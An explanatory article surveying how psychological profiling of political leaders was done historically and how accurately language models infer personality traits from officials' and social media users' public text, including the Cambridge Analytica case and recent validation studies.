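# Language Models and the Psychological Profiling of Officials

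## What psychological profiling is and how it was done before language models

Psychological profiling is the attempt to describe a person's traits, motives, beliefs and vulnerabilities well enough to predict how that person will act or respond. Governments have profiled foreign leaders since the Second World War, and more recently political consultants have tried to profile voters. A profile differs from a dossier, which is a file of facts, contacts and history on one person and may contain no psychology.

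For decades, a good psychological profile took skilled people weeks or months to produce, so only a short list of leaders got one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read someone's speeches, interviews and posts and write a character study in minutes. This raises the question of whether an adversary could use them to profile thousands of officials from the public record and work out which ones to flatter, frighten or deceive.

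Profiling a person takes four steps. Collection means gathering records of what the person has said and done. Linking means tying those records to a named individual, for example by establishing that an account, a voter record and a face belong to the same person. Inference means using the records to make claims about the person's character or to identify leverage points, which are facts someone could use to pressure them, such as debt, scandal or relatives within reach. Use means acting on the results, for example by tailoring a message, planning a negotiation or making a threat.

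Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A firm can hold five hundred facts about a voter but match them to someone else with the same name. If it matches them to the right person, it can still misjudge his personality. Even if it correctly judges that he worries a lot, it may not know which message would change his vote. Some uses do not depend on good inference at all, since a blackmailer with a genuine compromising photograph does not need to understand the victim's personality.

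### Traits, questionnaires and correlation

Most research on inferring character uses the Big Five, the standard trait model in psychology. It rates people on five scales: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). Researchers usually measure the traits with a questionnaire that people answer about themselves, which produces a self-report score. When a computer guesses someone's traits, researchers usually compare the guess with this score, although people can misjudge themselves or slant their answers.

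Correlation, written r, expresses how closely the guesses match the measure they are checked against. The positive values relevant here run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). A correlation of 0.4 means that the guesses account for about 16 per cent of the variation between people (0.4 squared), not that they are right 40 per cent of the time. If scores follow the usual bell curve, guesses at that level correctly place someone above or below the average about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

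### Leaders at a distance

Analysts cannot give foreign heads of government questionnaires, so they judge them from speeches, writings and records, a method called at-a-distance assessment. An early American attempt was a 68-page study of Adolf Hitler that the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, received in December 1942. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post (2003), in *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, called it "rather incoherent" and doubted that a policymaker would have known what to do with it. In 1943 the agency commissioned another study from the psychoanalyst Walter Langer, who interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler. Langer's study was far better, but he never learned how much decision makers relied on it.

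A different approach started from beliefs. Leites (1951), in *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, searched the writings of Lenin and Stalin for the rules that Bolsheviks thought necessary for effective political conduct. His "operational code" described how a ruling group thought politics worked and largely left out individual temperament. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, restated Leites's questions in general terms so that analysts could use any leader's record to study what the leader believes about the nature of political life and which tactics the leader thinks will succeed.

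Margaret Hermann, a psychologist and political scientist, developed leadership trait analysis, which assesses leaders by counting the words and phrases they use. It scores traits such as the need for power, distrust, self-confidence and the belief that one can control events. To score complexity of thought, for instance, she took the ratio of words and phrases that signal nuance to those that signal certainty. She then combined eight scores into six broad orientations towards foreign policy, including "expansionist" and "mediator".

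Counting was already done on a large scale before language models. Schafer and Lambert (2022), in *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)*, published counts for Hermann's traits and for operational codes drawn from more than 54 million words of leaders' speech. They warn that many single speeches are too short to produce meaningful numbers and advise users to pool several, which matters for anyone hoping to profile minor officials.

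Peter Suedfeld and colleagues measured integrative complexity, the degree to which a speaker distinguishes several points of view and then connects them, in thirty years of United Nations speeches on the Middle East. It fell just before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, but also in 1976, when no war followed. A drop in complexity seems to be a real but fallible sign of approaching war, and it seems to reflect the state of a crisis at least as much as the character of any speaker.

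The best-known government profiles came from the unit that Post founded at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1965 and led for 21 years. His analysts modeled their profiles on the psychiatric case study, combining a life history with an account of character. They paired a psychologist or psychiatrist with an expert on the leader's region. They read biographies and the local press, sent questions to embassies and debriefed ambassadors who had dealt with the leader in person.

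In August 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked the CIA to brief him thoroughly on the personalities of Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel before their peace talks at Camp David. The unit portrayed Sadat as absorbed in his place in history and bored by detail, and Begin as a legalist who fought over words and hated to yield. Another paper covered how to negotiate with both at once. Carter minimized direct contact between the two men. He once told Begin that Sadat was worried about Begin's preoccupation with details, though according to Post the worry was Carter's own.

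This is the clearest case in the older record of a profile that someone used, and Carter said afterwards that he "wouldn't change a word" of it. But the evidence that it helped is Carter's praise, relayed by the man who ran the unit, and nobody can say how the talks would have gone without the profiles. The profiles also drew on the impressions of officials who had met Sadat in person, which a language model limited to the public record would not have.

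A deeper problem with biography is that the same life can support more than one explanation. President Woodrow Wilson repeatedly wrecked his own plans by refusing to compromise, most famously over American entry into the League of Nations. Alexander and Juliette George traced this to a need to dominate that grew out of low self-esteem. Sigmund Freud and William Bullitt blamed unresolved feelings about Wilson's father, while Edwin Weinstein blamed a series of strokes. Each explanation fits much of the record, and the record alone has not settled which is right.

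Even a sound profile predicts only conditionally, because behaviour depends on situations the profiler cannot foresee. The psychologist David Winter, writing in Post's volume, argues that predictions should take an "if/then" form. He and his colleagues had described President George H. W. Bush as a peacemaker not inclined to violence, but noted that he reacted with anger when threatened by someone he saw as unlike himself. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Bush went to war. Winter counts this as consistent with the profile, though a sceptic would answer that a profile that allows for both peace and war is hard to prove wrong.

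### Facebook Likes and Cambridge Analytica

Social media gave researchers both behavioural records and questionnaire scores for each of tens of thousands of people, which people who studied leaders had never had. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, worked with 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and posts they had publicly endorsed. The researchers built a table of who liked what, reduced it to 100 patterns of taste, and fitted statistical models that predicted each trait from those patterns. They tested the models on people whose data they had held back.

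The model predicted plain facts about people better than it predicted personality. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time. Its personality predictions correlated with self-report scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that the openness figure was nearly as high as the correlation between scores when the same people took the questionnaire twice. But that correlation was only 0.50, so the comparison reflects the limited reliability of a short questionnaire as much as the predictive power of Likes. A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found similar correlations, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

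Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sold voter profiling to American campaigns, and its British affiliate SCL Elections became interested in this line of research. What followed is unusually well documented and includes all four steps. Commissioner Noah Phillips set out the facts in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 *Opinion of the Commission*. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never contested the complaint, so the commission took the allegations as true.

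In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app whose American users answered survey questions for a few dollars. The app collected data from some 250,000 to 270,000 of these users and, because Facebook then allowed it, from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained a model on the survey answers and used it to score the friends, who had not taken the survey, from their Likes alone. His team matched the scores to voter records, and at least 30 million of the people were identifiable American consumers. Cambridge Analytica used the results to profile voters and target advertising. The company and its affiliate paid more than $500,000 for the work.

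The collection and linking of data plainly succeeded, but the accuracy of the inferences is more doubtful. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) reviewed 700 terabytes of seized and volunteered material and found mostly standard, freely available software. It judged that accuracy on people outside the training data "was likely much lower" than on those inside it. Internal messages showed that some staff were sceptical too. In an email described by The Outline, a news site, Kogan wrote that his predictions were six times likelier to get all five of a person's traits wrong than all five right. If errors on the five traits were independent, his predictions were right about 41 per cent of the time on each trait.

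Kogan also told British MPs in 2018 that the scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average on every trait. Both can be true if, for example, predictions correlate with the truth at 0.3 and are as spread out as real scores. Their average squared error is then 2 × (1 − 0.3), or 1.4 times the variance between people. On the same scale, the error is 2 for random guesses and 1 for calling everyone average. An analyst can fix this by moving every prediction towards the average, but then nearly everyone comes out close to average, which makes the predictions less appealing to buyers.

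There is even less evidence on how the profiles were used. Phillips records that the company told Kogan its clients had given very positive feedback, but a company would be likely to say this to a supplier it hoped to keep. The ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University, told the US Senate in May 2018 that effective targeting by predicted personality struck him as "implausible" and that nobody had publicly produced evidence that it worked, according to the university's news site, Tufts Now. He thought rough personality estimates would add little to what campaigns already knew about voters from ordinary records. The profiles may still have had some effect, but the affair is good evidence only of how easily a company could take and match the data. It does not prove that psychological targeting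 can swing elections, though it is often cited as proof.

### What language models changed

Kogan's model could score only the traits for which he had survey answers, and only people with a record of Likes. Kosinski and colleagues stated that predicting further attributes would require suitable training data. A language model works zero-shot, so a user can ask about vanity, resentment or loyalty to a patron without first collecting thousands of labelled examples of each. It can also read the speeches of a Polish mayor or an Indonesian general in the original language, although it will do better in languages with a large written record.

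The output has also changed. Earlier systems returned numbers that an analyst had to interpret, while a language model returns paragraphs that a busy official or a criminal can read immediately. Post and his co-authors describe two older traditions, in which academics counted a few variables across many leaders and government analysts wrote rounded portraits of a few. A language model produces something that looks like the portrait, with closer to the amount of labour needed for the count. In 1960 the CIA assembled about twenty specialists to assess Nikita Khrushchev alone, and Post's unit later had to survey senior officials to decide which leaders to profile. Language models require so little labour that nobody needs to make that choice.

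Researchers have tested the quality of these portraits on social media users and, less often, on politicians. Fluent writing does not show that a portrait is good, because a model could write any of the three explanations of Woodrow Wilson equally fluently.

### Why officials are different

Officials leave far more text than ordinary people do, including speeches, explanations of votes, interviews, committee transcripts and years of posts, but staff write much of it. Winter argues that scores from major speeches still reflect the leader, because leaders choose their speechwriters and review the drafts. This argument is persuasive for a president's major addresses but weaker for a legislator whose press office posts all day. The amount of text also varies between officials, and a deputy minister may have left only a handful of transcribed statements.

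Rank also affects what a profile can predict. The political scientist Fred Greenstein argued that personality matters most when a person holds a strategic position, the situation is unstable, and neither precedent nor routine dictates what to do. Few junior officials meet those conditions in their daily work, so a profile will be of little use in predicting their decisions in office. It can be more useful in predicting how they would respond to a flattering stranger or a threatening phone call, because no procedure manual governs those responses.

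Finally, more people have a reason to target officials, including foreign intelligence services, lobbyists, extortionists and political rivals. An intelligence service may need only one recruit, whereas a campaign has to persuade a great many voters. Suppose the service ranks ten thousand officials on some trait, using estimates that have a correlation of only 0.3 with their true scores. About 22% of the officials it places in the top tenth would belong there, compared with 10% by chance. The ranking would be a poor way to judge any one person, but it could help shorten a list if failed approaches had few consequences for the service.

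## Inferring personality from social media posts

Aleksandr Kogan needed survey answers before he could score strangers for Cambridge Analytica. A language model might not need them, because its training text contains many descriptions of what people are like and how they talk. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models people's Facebook posts and asked for a score on each Big Five trait, without providing any scored examples.

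### The Facebook study

The posts came from MyPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. It let people take real personality tests and donate their profile data to research. Peters and Matz drew a random sample of 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. Their average age was 24, and 63% were women. Each model scored a person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20. The researchers repeated every rating three times and averaged the results.

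Across the five traits, the scores correlated with self-reports at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. GPT-4's correlation was highest for openness (0.33), followed by extraversion and agreeableness (both 0.32), neuroticism (0.29) and conscientiousness (0.26). The lowest correlation in the study was GPT-3.5's 0.22 for conscientiousness. GPT-4 had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 on every trait, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

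Older methods had been more accurate. Peters and Matz cite an earlier system, trained specifically on Facebook posts, that averaged 0.37, and Kosinski and colleagues had reached 0.43 for openness from Likes alone. But anyone with access to ChatGPT could now achieve most of that accuracy without collecting any questionnaires.

When estimating self-reported personality scores, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. Both models also exaggerated the sex difference in agreeableness. Women's self-reported scores were slightly higher than men's, by about 0.15 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), but the gap in both models' scores was about 0.9. Peters and Matz also compared the older and younger halves of the sample. GPT-3.5 made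 larger errors for the older half on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, and GPT-4's errors showed no difference by age.

The correlations were about the same for each sex and age group. So a ranking of men alone would be roughly as accurate as a ranking of women alone, but a mixed list sorted by agreeableness would have too many women at the top. Peters and Matz could not tell whether such errors came from stereotypes in the training text or from real differences in how people express themselves online.

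### Later tests on posts

The closest replication used newer models and did no better. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each model ten times on each person's posts from each year. After they averaged all the runs and corrected for errors in the questionnaire, the correlations still ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. These users wrote less than the Americans had, averaging 59 entries in the first year and 35 in the second, so the result does not show that the newer models were worse.

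The two models' scores matched each other much more closely than they matched people's questionnaire answers. When Marengo and colleagues compared the models' average scores, the correlations were 0.58 for neuroticism and 0.83 for extraversion. Apparently, different models produce similar scores from a person's posts, but those scores are only loosely related to how the person answers a questionnaire. An analyst who ran a second model as a check would usually get a similar answer, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the first was accurate.

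Results on Twitter were more erratic. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, gave GPT-4o up to 100 tweets from each of 294 people. Correlations reached 0.28 for neuroticism but were slightly below zero for openness, the trait GPT-4 had judged best on Facebook. GPT-4o's results were more even on essays by 2,347 psychology students who had written down whatever came into their heads for 20 minutes, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.29 for all five traits.

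Some studies report much higher figures because they measure something different. *From Post To Personality* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) predicts Myers-Briggs types, which put people in one of two categories on each of four scales. Its system, trained on labelled examples, got between 89% and 95% of the categories right on a dataset of 8,675 users of a personality forum. People on such forums often mention their own type, which can give the answer away. The percentages also depend on how common each category is. One older model tested for comparison was right 86% of the time on the "sensing" versus "intuition" scale, although it was barely better than chance at telling the two kinds of user apart. A model can score that well by putting nearly everyone in the larger category.

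### Text that people produced for the purpose

People reveal more about their personality when someone asks the right questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed 566 Americans. Its scores correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.443 on average. Another review, *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), reports that the chatbot did best when its task was to assess personality and worst when it behaved as an ordinary assistant. Li and colleagues cite this experiment and the Facebook study under the same reference number, so a reader could easily mistake the interview result of 0.443 for the accuracy of inferring personality from posts.

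Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, wrote 20 questions, four for each trait, for Gemini 2.5 Flash to explore in short conversations. Correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.38 is about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the chatbot's profile about as accurate as the questionnaire's, at around 4 out of 5 for both. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since people tend to accept general descriptions of themselves.

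Models can also infer personality from open-ended speech. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the best agreement with self-reports. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.415 for the streams of thought. It also lists the correlations from three studies that used specially trained models: 0.37 on job interview answers, about 0.40 on the life stories of 1,409 people, and 0.53 on open-ended answers from 904 people. In all of these studies, a researcher or an employer had asked people to speak or write.

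Someone profiling strangers would not have access to most of this material. They would have only what the target chose to publish, unless they could get the target to talk, for example by posing as a journalist. The results from ordinary posts, around 0.3 or lower, are therefore a better guide to mass profiling than those from interviews.

Models can also infer personality poorly from interviews. For *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) collected 555 interviews in which American adults described recent experiences, such as stressful work or illness. They tested three models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, on the 518 people with complete questionnaires. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative. Part of the gap between these results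 and those of Matšenas and colleagues may be due to the questions, since Matšenas and colleagues wrote each one to bring out a particular trait, while these interviewers asked about events and coping.

More text also improves accuracy, but only up to a point. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, Zhu and colleagues cut the interviews to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most correlations fell below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the correlations rose to about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and using whole transcripts did not improve them further. Peters and Matz likewise got much of their accuracy from the first 20 status updates, roughly 340 words. Many active social media users write that much within weeks.

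Training a model on labelled interviews produced much better results for some traits. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the same 518 people. Without training, GPT-5 mini reached 0.158 at best. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. On the remaining fifth, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness in the better of two runs. Neuroticism was about 0.4 in both runs, extraversion was 0.39 in one and 0.17 in the other, and openness was slightly negative in both.

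The two highest figures may be inflated. The sample combined firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, students and other members of the public, and the questions varied between the groups. A trained model could learn to recognise a firefighter or a student and predict the average score for that group, which would raise the correlation even if the model could barely distinguish individuals within it. Still, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that customised models agreed better with self-reports and that zero-shot models did worst. An organisation with money could pay volunteers to complete questionnaires and train a model on the results, as Kogan did. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on interviews with one group of people would work on posts by another.

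The most impressive figure, 0.75, comes from stories written by a language model. Wigler and colleagues took the questionnaire scores of 290 people and had one model turn each set of scores into a character description. A second model wrote a life story from the description, and a third estimated the original scores from the story. The third model did this very well, which shows that models can express a personality in text and recover it. But the story contained that personality because a model was instructed to include it. Real people leave much of their personality out of what they write, and Wigler and colleagues warn against comparing their figure with results from human text.

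### The trouble with self-reports

All of these correlations use people's own answers as the standard of truth, although people can misjudge or flatter themselves. If a politician's answers were flattering and a model's estimate was more accurate, a study of this kind would count the difference as the model's error. Matšenas and colleagues call such validation "inherently circular" because nobody can observe true personality directly.

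Random error in the questionnaires is the easier part of the problem. Even perfect estimates of people's agreeableness would correlate imperfectly with a noisy measure of it. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Marengo and colleagues used a questionnaire with only two items per trait. Its estimated reliability for agreeableness was 0.32, which would cap the correlation at about 0.57. They therefore corrected their figures for this error, but the corrected figures were still 0.31 or lower, so noise in the questionnaire cannot explain most of the shortfall. It is an even weaker explanation in the Facebook study, where people answered 20 items per trait.

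Consistent self-flattery is harder to correct for, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Peters and Matz had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30 on average, and GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' at 0.28. By this measure, GPT-4's scores matched the friends' ratings about as closely as the users' own ratings did. But the sample was small, and the friends had filled in only a ten-item questionnaire.

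Both models' scores for conscientiousness agreed better with the friends' view of the users than with the users' view of themselves. The friends' view and the models' scores may both reflect something that people miss about themselves, or the scores may repeat the friends' mistakes, as Peters and Matz thought possible. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

Studies of diaries give a more favourable comparison. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models' ratings of psychiatric symptoms correlated with self-reports at 0.42, while earlier research had found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a news article about the work by Wright and colleagues, said that AI might understand people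 better than their close friends and family. However, Wright and colleagues had compared their results with published figures on how well people know each other, and had not tested the models against the participants' own friends and relatives.

Predicting behaviour is a better test, since it does not depend on anyone's opinion of a person's character. Wright and colleagues found that the models' trait scores predicted daily behaviour, stress and whether someone had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. This is evidence that the scores capture more than self-image. It is less clear how much of their predictive power reflects character, because someone who talks about a bad week in a video diary has already revealed their stress. Li and colleagues, reviewing the field in June 2026, concluded that prediction of real-world outcomes remained largely untested. None of this work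 examined how people respond to flattery, threats or an approach from a stranger, which is what a hostile profiler would most want to know.

### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a group of people, and it is easy to overestimate how well it applies to any one of them. Suppose a model's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.3, about the level found in the Facebook study. The model's scores then account for 9% of the variation in the true scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that the model places someone on the correct side of the median is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 60%.

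The table applies the same assumption to the 0.44 from chatbot interviews and to the 0.72 that Zhu and colleagues obtained for conscientiousness in 2026.

| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Correct side of the median | Share of the model's top tenth who belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 9% | about 60% | about 22% |
| 0.44 | 19% | about 65% | about 29% |
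| 0.72 | 52% | about 76% | about 49% |

If a profiler used scores that have a correlation of 0.3 with anxiety to pick the 100 most anxious people in a group of 1,000, about 29 of those 100 would be calmer than the group's median.

The uncertainty about a single person is greater still. If the model rates someone one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people, the best estimate of their true score is only 0.3 standard deviations above average, higher than about 62%. There is a 95% chance that their true score lies between roughly the 6th and 98th percentiles. Without the model, that range would be the 2.5th to the 97.5th, so the profile narrows it very little.

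The same weak scores can be useful for a large group. If a campaign divided 10,000 voters into a higher and a lower half by predicted extraversion, the higher half would be about 0.48 standard deviations more extraverted on average. This difference is reliable because random errors cancel out over thousands of people. An advertiser who sends each half a different message can therefore tolerate many individual mistakes, but a negotiator assessing one minister can't average out the errors. How accurate models are on politicians is a separate question.

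Averaging also does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If a model rates women as far more agreeable than they rate themselves, a larger sample only makes the mistaken difference look more certain.

Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each estimate from 0 to 1, but the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. On the tweets, its ratings averaged about 0.8 for extraversion and openness, although its correlations for those traits were roughly 0.1 and slightly below zero, respectively. On the essays, the average error grew when they kept only the high-confidence estimates. Repeating the question does not reveal the errors either. In Zhu, Jin and Coifman's interviews, GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same trait scores each time it assessed a person, even though the models' scores had little relation to that person's own answers.

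## Inferring the personality of politicians from their public words

Politicians rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, so most studies of them compare a model's judgements with those of people who read the same words or know the same public figure. The test on ordinary users instead compared models' scores with the users' own answers, which correlated at about 0.3. A model can agree closely with other people about how a politician comes across and still be wrong about the politician's personality.

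### What German politicians display

For *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) collected interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches by 46 leading German politicians from 2017 to 2024. They looked for two broad traits instead of the Big Five: agency, the drive to get ahead, and communion, the drive to get along. They defined agency as assertiveness and the will to take control, and communion as empathy and compassion.

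Three people coded 1,000 sentences by hand for strong and weak cues to personality traits. A strong cue states the trait openly, as when a party leader promises to carry out a policy regardless of who stands in the way. A weak cue only hints at it, as in a promise to "push this policy forward". The coders' agreement on agency and communion was between 0.70 and 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This moderate agreement limits how well any model can do, because no model can agree with all the coders when they disagree with one another. The coders found no strong cue in 94% of the sentences and no cue of either kind in 89%.

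Birkenmaier and Lechner then tested five models on a larger set of hand-coded sentences. They trained two older types of model on coded examples: a support vector machine, which counts words, and XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model. They gave the other three, which were chatbot-style models, instructions and sometimes a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The table gives each model's best F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of real cues that it found. The score is averaged over three categories (agency, communion and neither). A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among three equally common categories would get about 0.33.

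| Model | How they used it | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions | 0.76 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Trained on coded sentences | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine | Trained on coded sentences | 0.63 |
| Llama 3-8B | Instructions | about 0.60 |

They chose few-shot prompting with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In a simpler test, it was also the only model to classify all 18 items correctly under both the strict and the looser definition of a cue. Some items were very easy, such as "I am a born leader".

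These scores probably overstate how well the method works on ordinary political text. In the test sets, a third or half of the sentences contained no cue, compared with about nine in ten in real speeches and posts. If 60 of 1,000 ordinary sentences contain strong cues and the rest are neutral, a model that finds 80% of the cues and wrongly flags 10% of the neutral sentences would flag 48 sentences correctly and 94 incorrectly, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

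As a further check, Birkenmaier and Lechner used DeepSeek-V3 to compare parties. As they expected, politicians on the left showed more communion. The model found it in 19% of sentences from the Left party, 12% from the Greens, 10% from the Social Democrats, 8% from the Christian Democrats and about 6% from both the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. The human coders had found communion in only about 7% of sentences overall, so the model may have overcounted.

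This pattern is weaker evidence about personality than it looks. The description of communion that Birkenmaier and Lechner started from includes understanding "the needs of disadvantaged people", which is also a standard subject for left-wing parties. A politician who talks about poverty because their party campaigns on it would score as compassionate. Birkenmaier and Lechner compared their coding rules with a standard scheme for coding ideology and found that the two overlap but are not the same, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

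They also applied the model to the televised debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in September 2024, after machine-translating the transcript into German. In Trump's sentences, 63% of the cues showed agency and 37% communion, compared with 41% and 59% in Harris's. This fitted the expectation that Trump would project dominance.

However, the result depends on how one counts. Only about 10% of Trump's 655 sentences contained any cue, compared with about 23% of Harris's 320. Counted per sentence, about 6% of Trump's sentences displayed agency and about 9% of Harris's did, though Trump's shorter sentences may explain part of the difference. Trump appears more dominant if one compares the two traits within each speaker, but Harris does if one compares their rates per sentence. A profile that reported only one of these comparisons would sound just as confident while omitting the conflicting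 result.

### What happened when the model changed

In May 2026, Linde, Sun and colleagues published *Making Uncertainty Visible*, which tested how far the party pattern depended on Birkenmaier and Lechner's choices. They ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under many reasonable alternatives to see whether the result holds. They varied the model, the instructions, the definition of a cue, the sample of sentences and the statistical test, producing 960 combinations. For each one, they estimated whether parties with more authoritarian positions displayed less communion.

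Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original result, but their size varied with the model. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 consistently gave much lower estimates than the others. When Linde and colleagues took the same number of sentences from each party, most of the estimates were no longer clearly different from zero. That sample had only 2,100 sentences, so the estimates were bound to be somewhat less precise.

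Some models also failed to give usable answers. Teuken, one of the language models, never classified more than half of the sentences under any settings. The failures were spread unevenly among the parties, so dropping the unclassified sentences could distort a comparison. Bigger language models did not do better than smaller ones. Support vector machines classified every sentence and performed about as well as several of the newer methods. Linde and colleagues concluded that Birkenmaier and Lechner could probably have reached the same result with support vector machines.

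The reanalysis did not rerun DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o because the researchers believed they could not exactly reproduce models they could not host themselves. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the two best models are reliable. It also tested a pattern across parties, but the choice of model could matter more when profiling a single politician from less text.

### Displayed traits and real ones

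Agreement with human coders shows that a model can recognise the traits a text displays, but not that the speaker has them, because the coders also saw only the text. Birkenmaier and Lechner make this distinction using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which observers can only infer a politician's personality from cues such as statements and gestures. These cues come partly from the politician's character and partly from deliberate self-presentation, and nobody can tell from a given cue how much each contributed.

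A minister has spent years learning which traits to show in public. This doesn't undermine Birkenmaier and Lechner's work, because they wanted to measure the image that voters see. A rival campaign might want the same thing. But it is a serious problem for an intelligence service that wants to know how the minister will behave in private.

In the German data, politicians displayed considerably more communion on social media than in interviews, while agency varied less. A profile built from their Facebook posts would therefore make them seem kinder than one built from their broadcast interviews. Perhaps they, or the staff who run their accounts, choose warmer words when they have time to edit.

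Birkenmaier and Lechner describe an earlier attempt to profile legislators that had even less to check its results against. Adam Ramey and colleagues scored the Big Five traits of members of the US Congress from their floor speeches, using a model that other researchers had already trained. They did not compare its scores with human coding of the speeches. The scores correlated with how often members responded to surveys, which suggests that they captured something about behaviour, but this is far from enough to confirm that they measured five separate traits.

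### Politicians who answered the questionnaire

Researchers can ask politicians about themselves, but few agree to answer. After Denmark's 2015 election, researchers invited all 798 candidates to take a survey that included 24 questions about personality, and 239 completed it. Pipal (2024), in *Blueprints and fingerprints*, considers this a good result because two earlier surveys of politicians had response rates of 4% and 21%. The respondents resembled the full field in the share who won seats and in party membership, except that Christian Democrats were overrepresented. Only 46 respondents had been elected.

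The questionnaire measured six traits under a model called HEXACO. Most resemble the Big Five, but the sixth, honesty-humility, describes people who avoid manipulating others and do not expect special treatment. Pipal compared the answers with 53,062 speeches by 70 respondents who had spoken in parliament between 1997 and 2018. An automated method scored how positive or negative each speech was.

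Three traits were related to the tone of speeches. Politicians who were one standard deviation higher in emotionality, which includes fearfulness and anxiety, gave speeches that were 0.10 standard deviations more negative. Those higher in honesty-humility were also more negative, by 0.07, and those higher in agreeableness were more positive, by 0.09. Extraversion and conscientiousness had no clear relationship with tone. Nearly all the politicians described themselves as very extraverted, which left little variation in extraversion to compare with tone.

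The same study included 156,772 tweets by 95 politicians, but almost none of the relationships in the tweets were statistically significant. The exception was agreeableness among candidates who had never sat in parliament. The sample may have been too small, because the effects in speeches also lost significance when Pipal looked only at the 47 members of parliament who had Twitter accounts.

These effects are too small for a single speech to reveal much about the speaker. The circumstances mattered more. A politician's later contributions to a debate, which are usually less scripted than the first, were 0.43 standard deviations more negative, perhaps because members often speak again to attack a previous speaker. Pipal also tested only whether traits explain tone, and did not try to infer politicians' traits from their speeches.

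Staff may write much of what politicians say, which could hide the politicians' own personalities. Pipal therefore expected personality to be more strongly related to tone in the less scripted contributions in the Danish data, but found no difference. The result is mildly reassuring and fits the view that good speechwriters imitate their employers. However, it concerns only the tone of parliamentary speeches, and the comparison depends on first contributions being prepared and later ones being unprepared.

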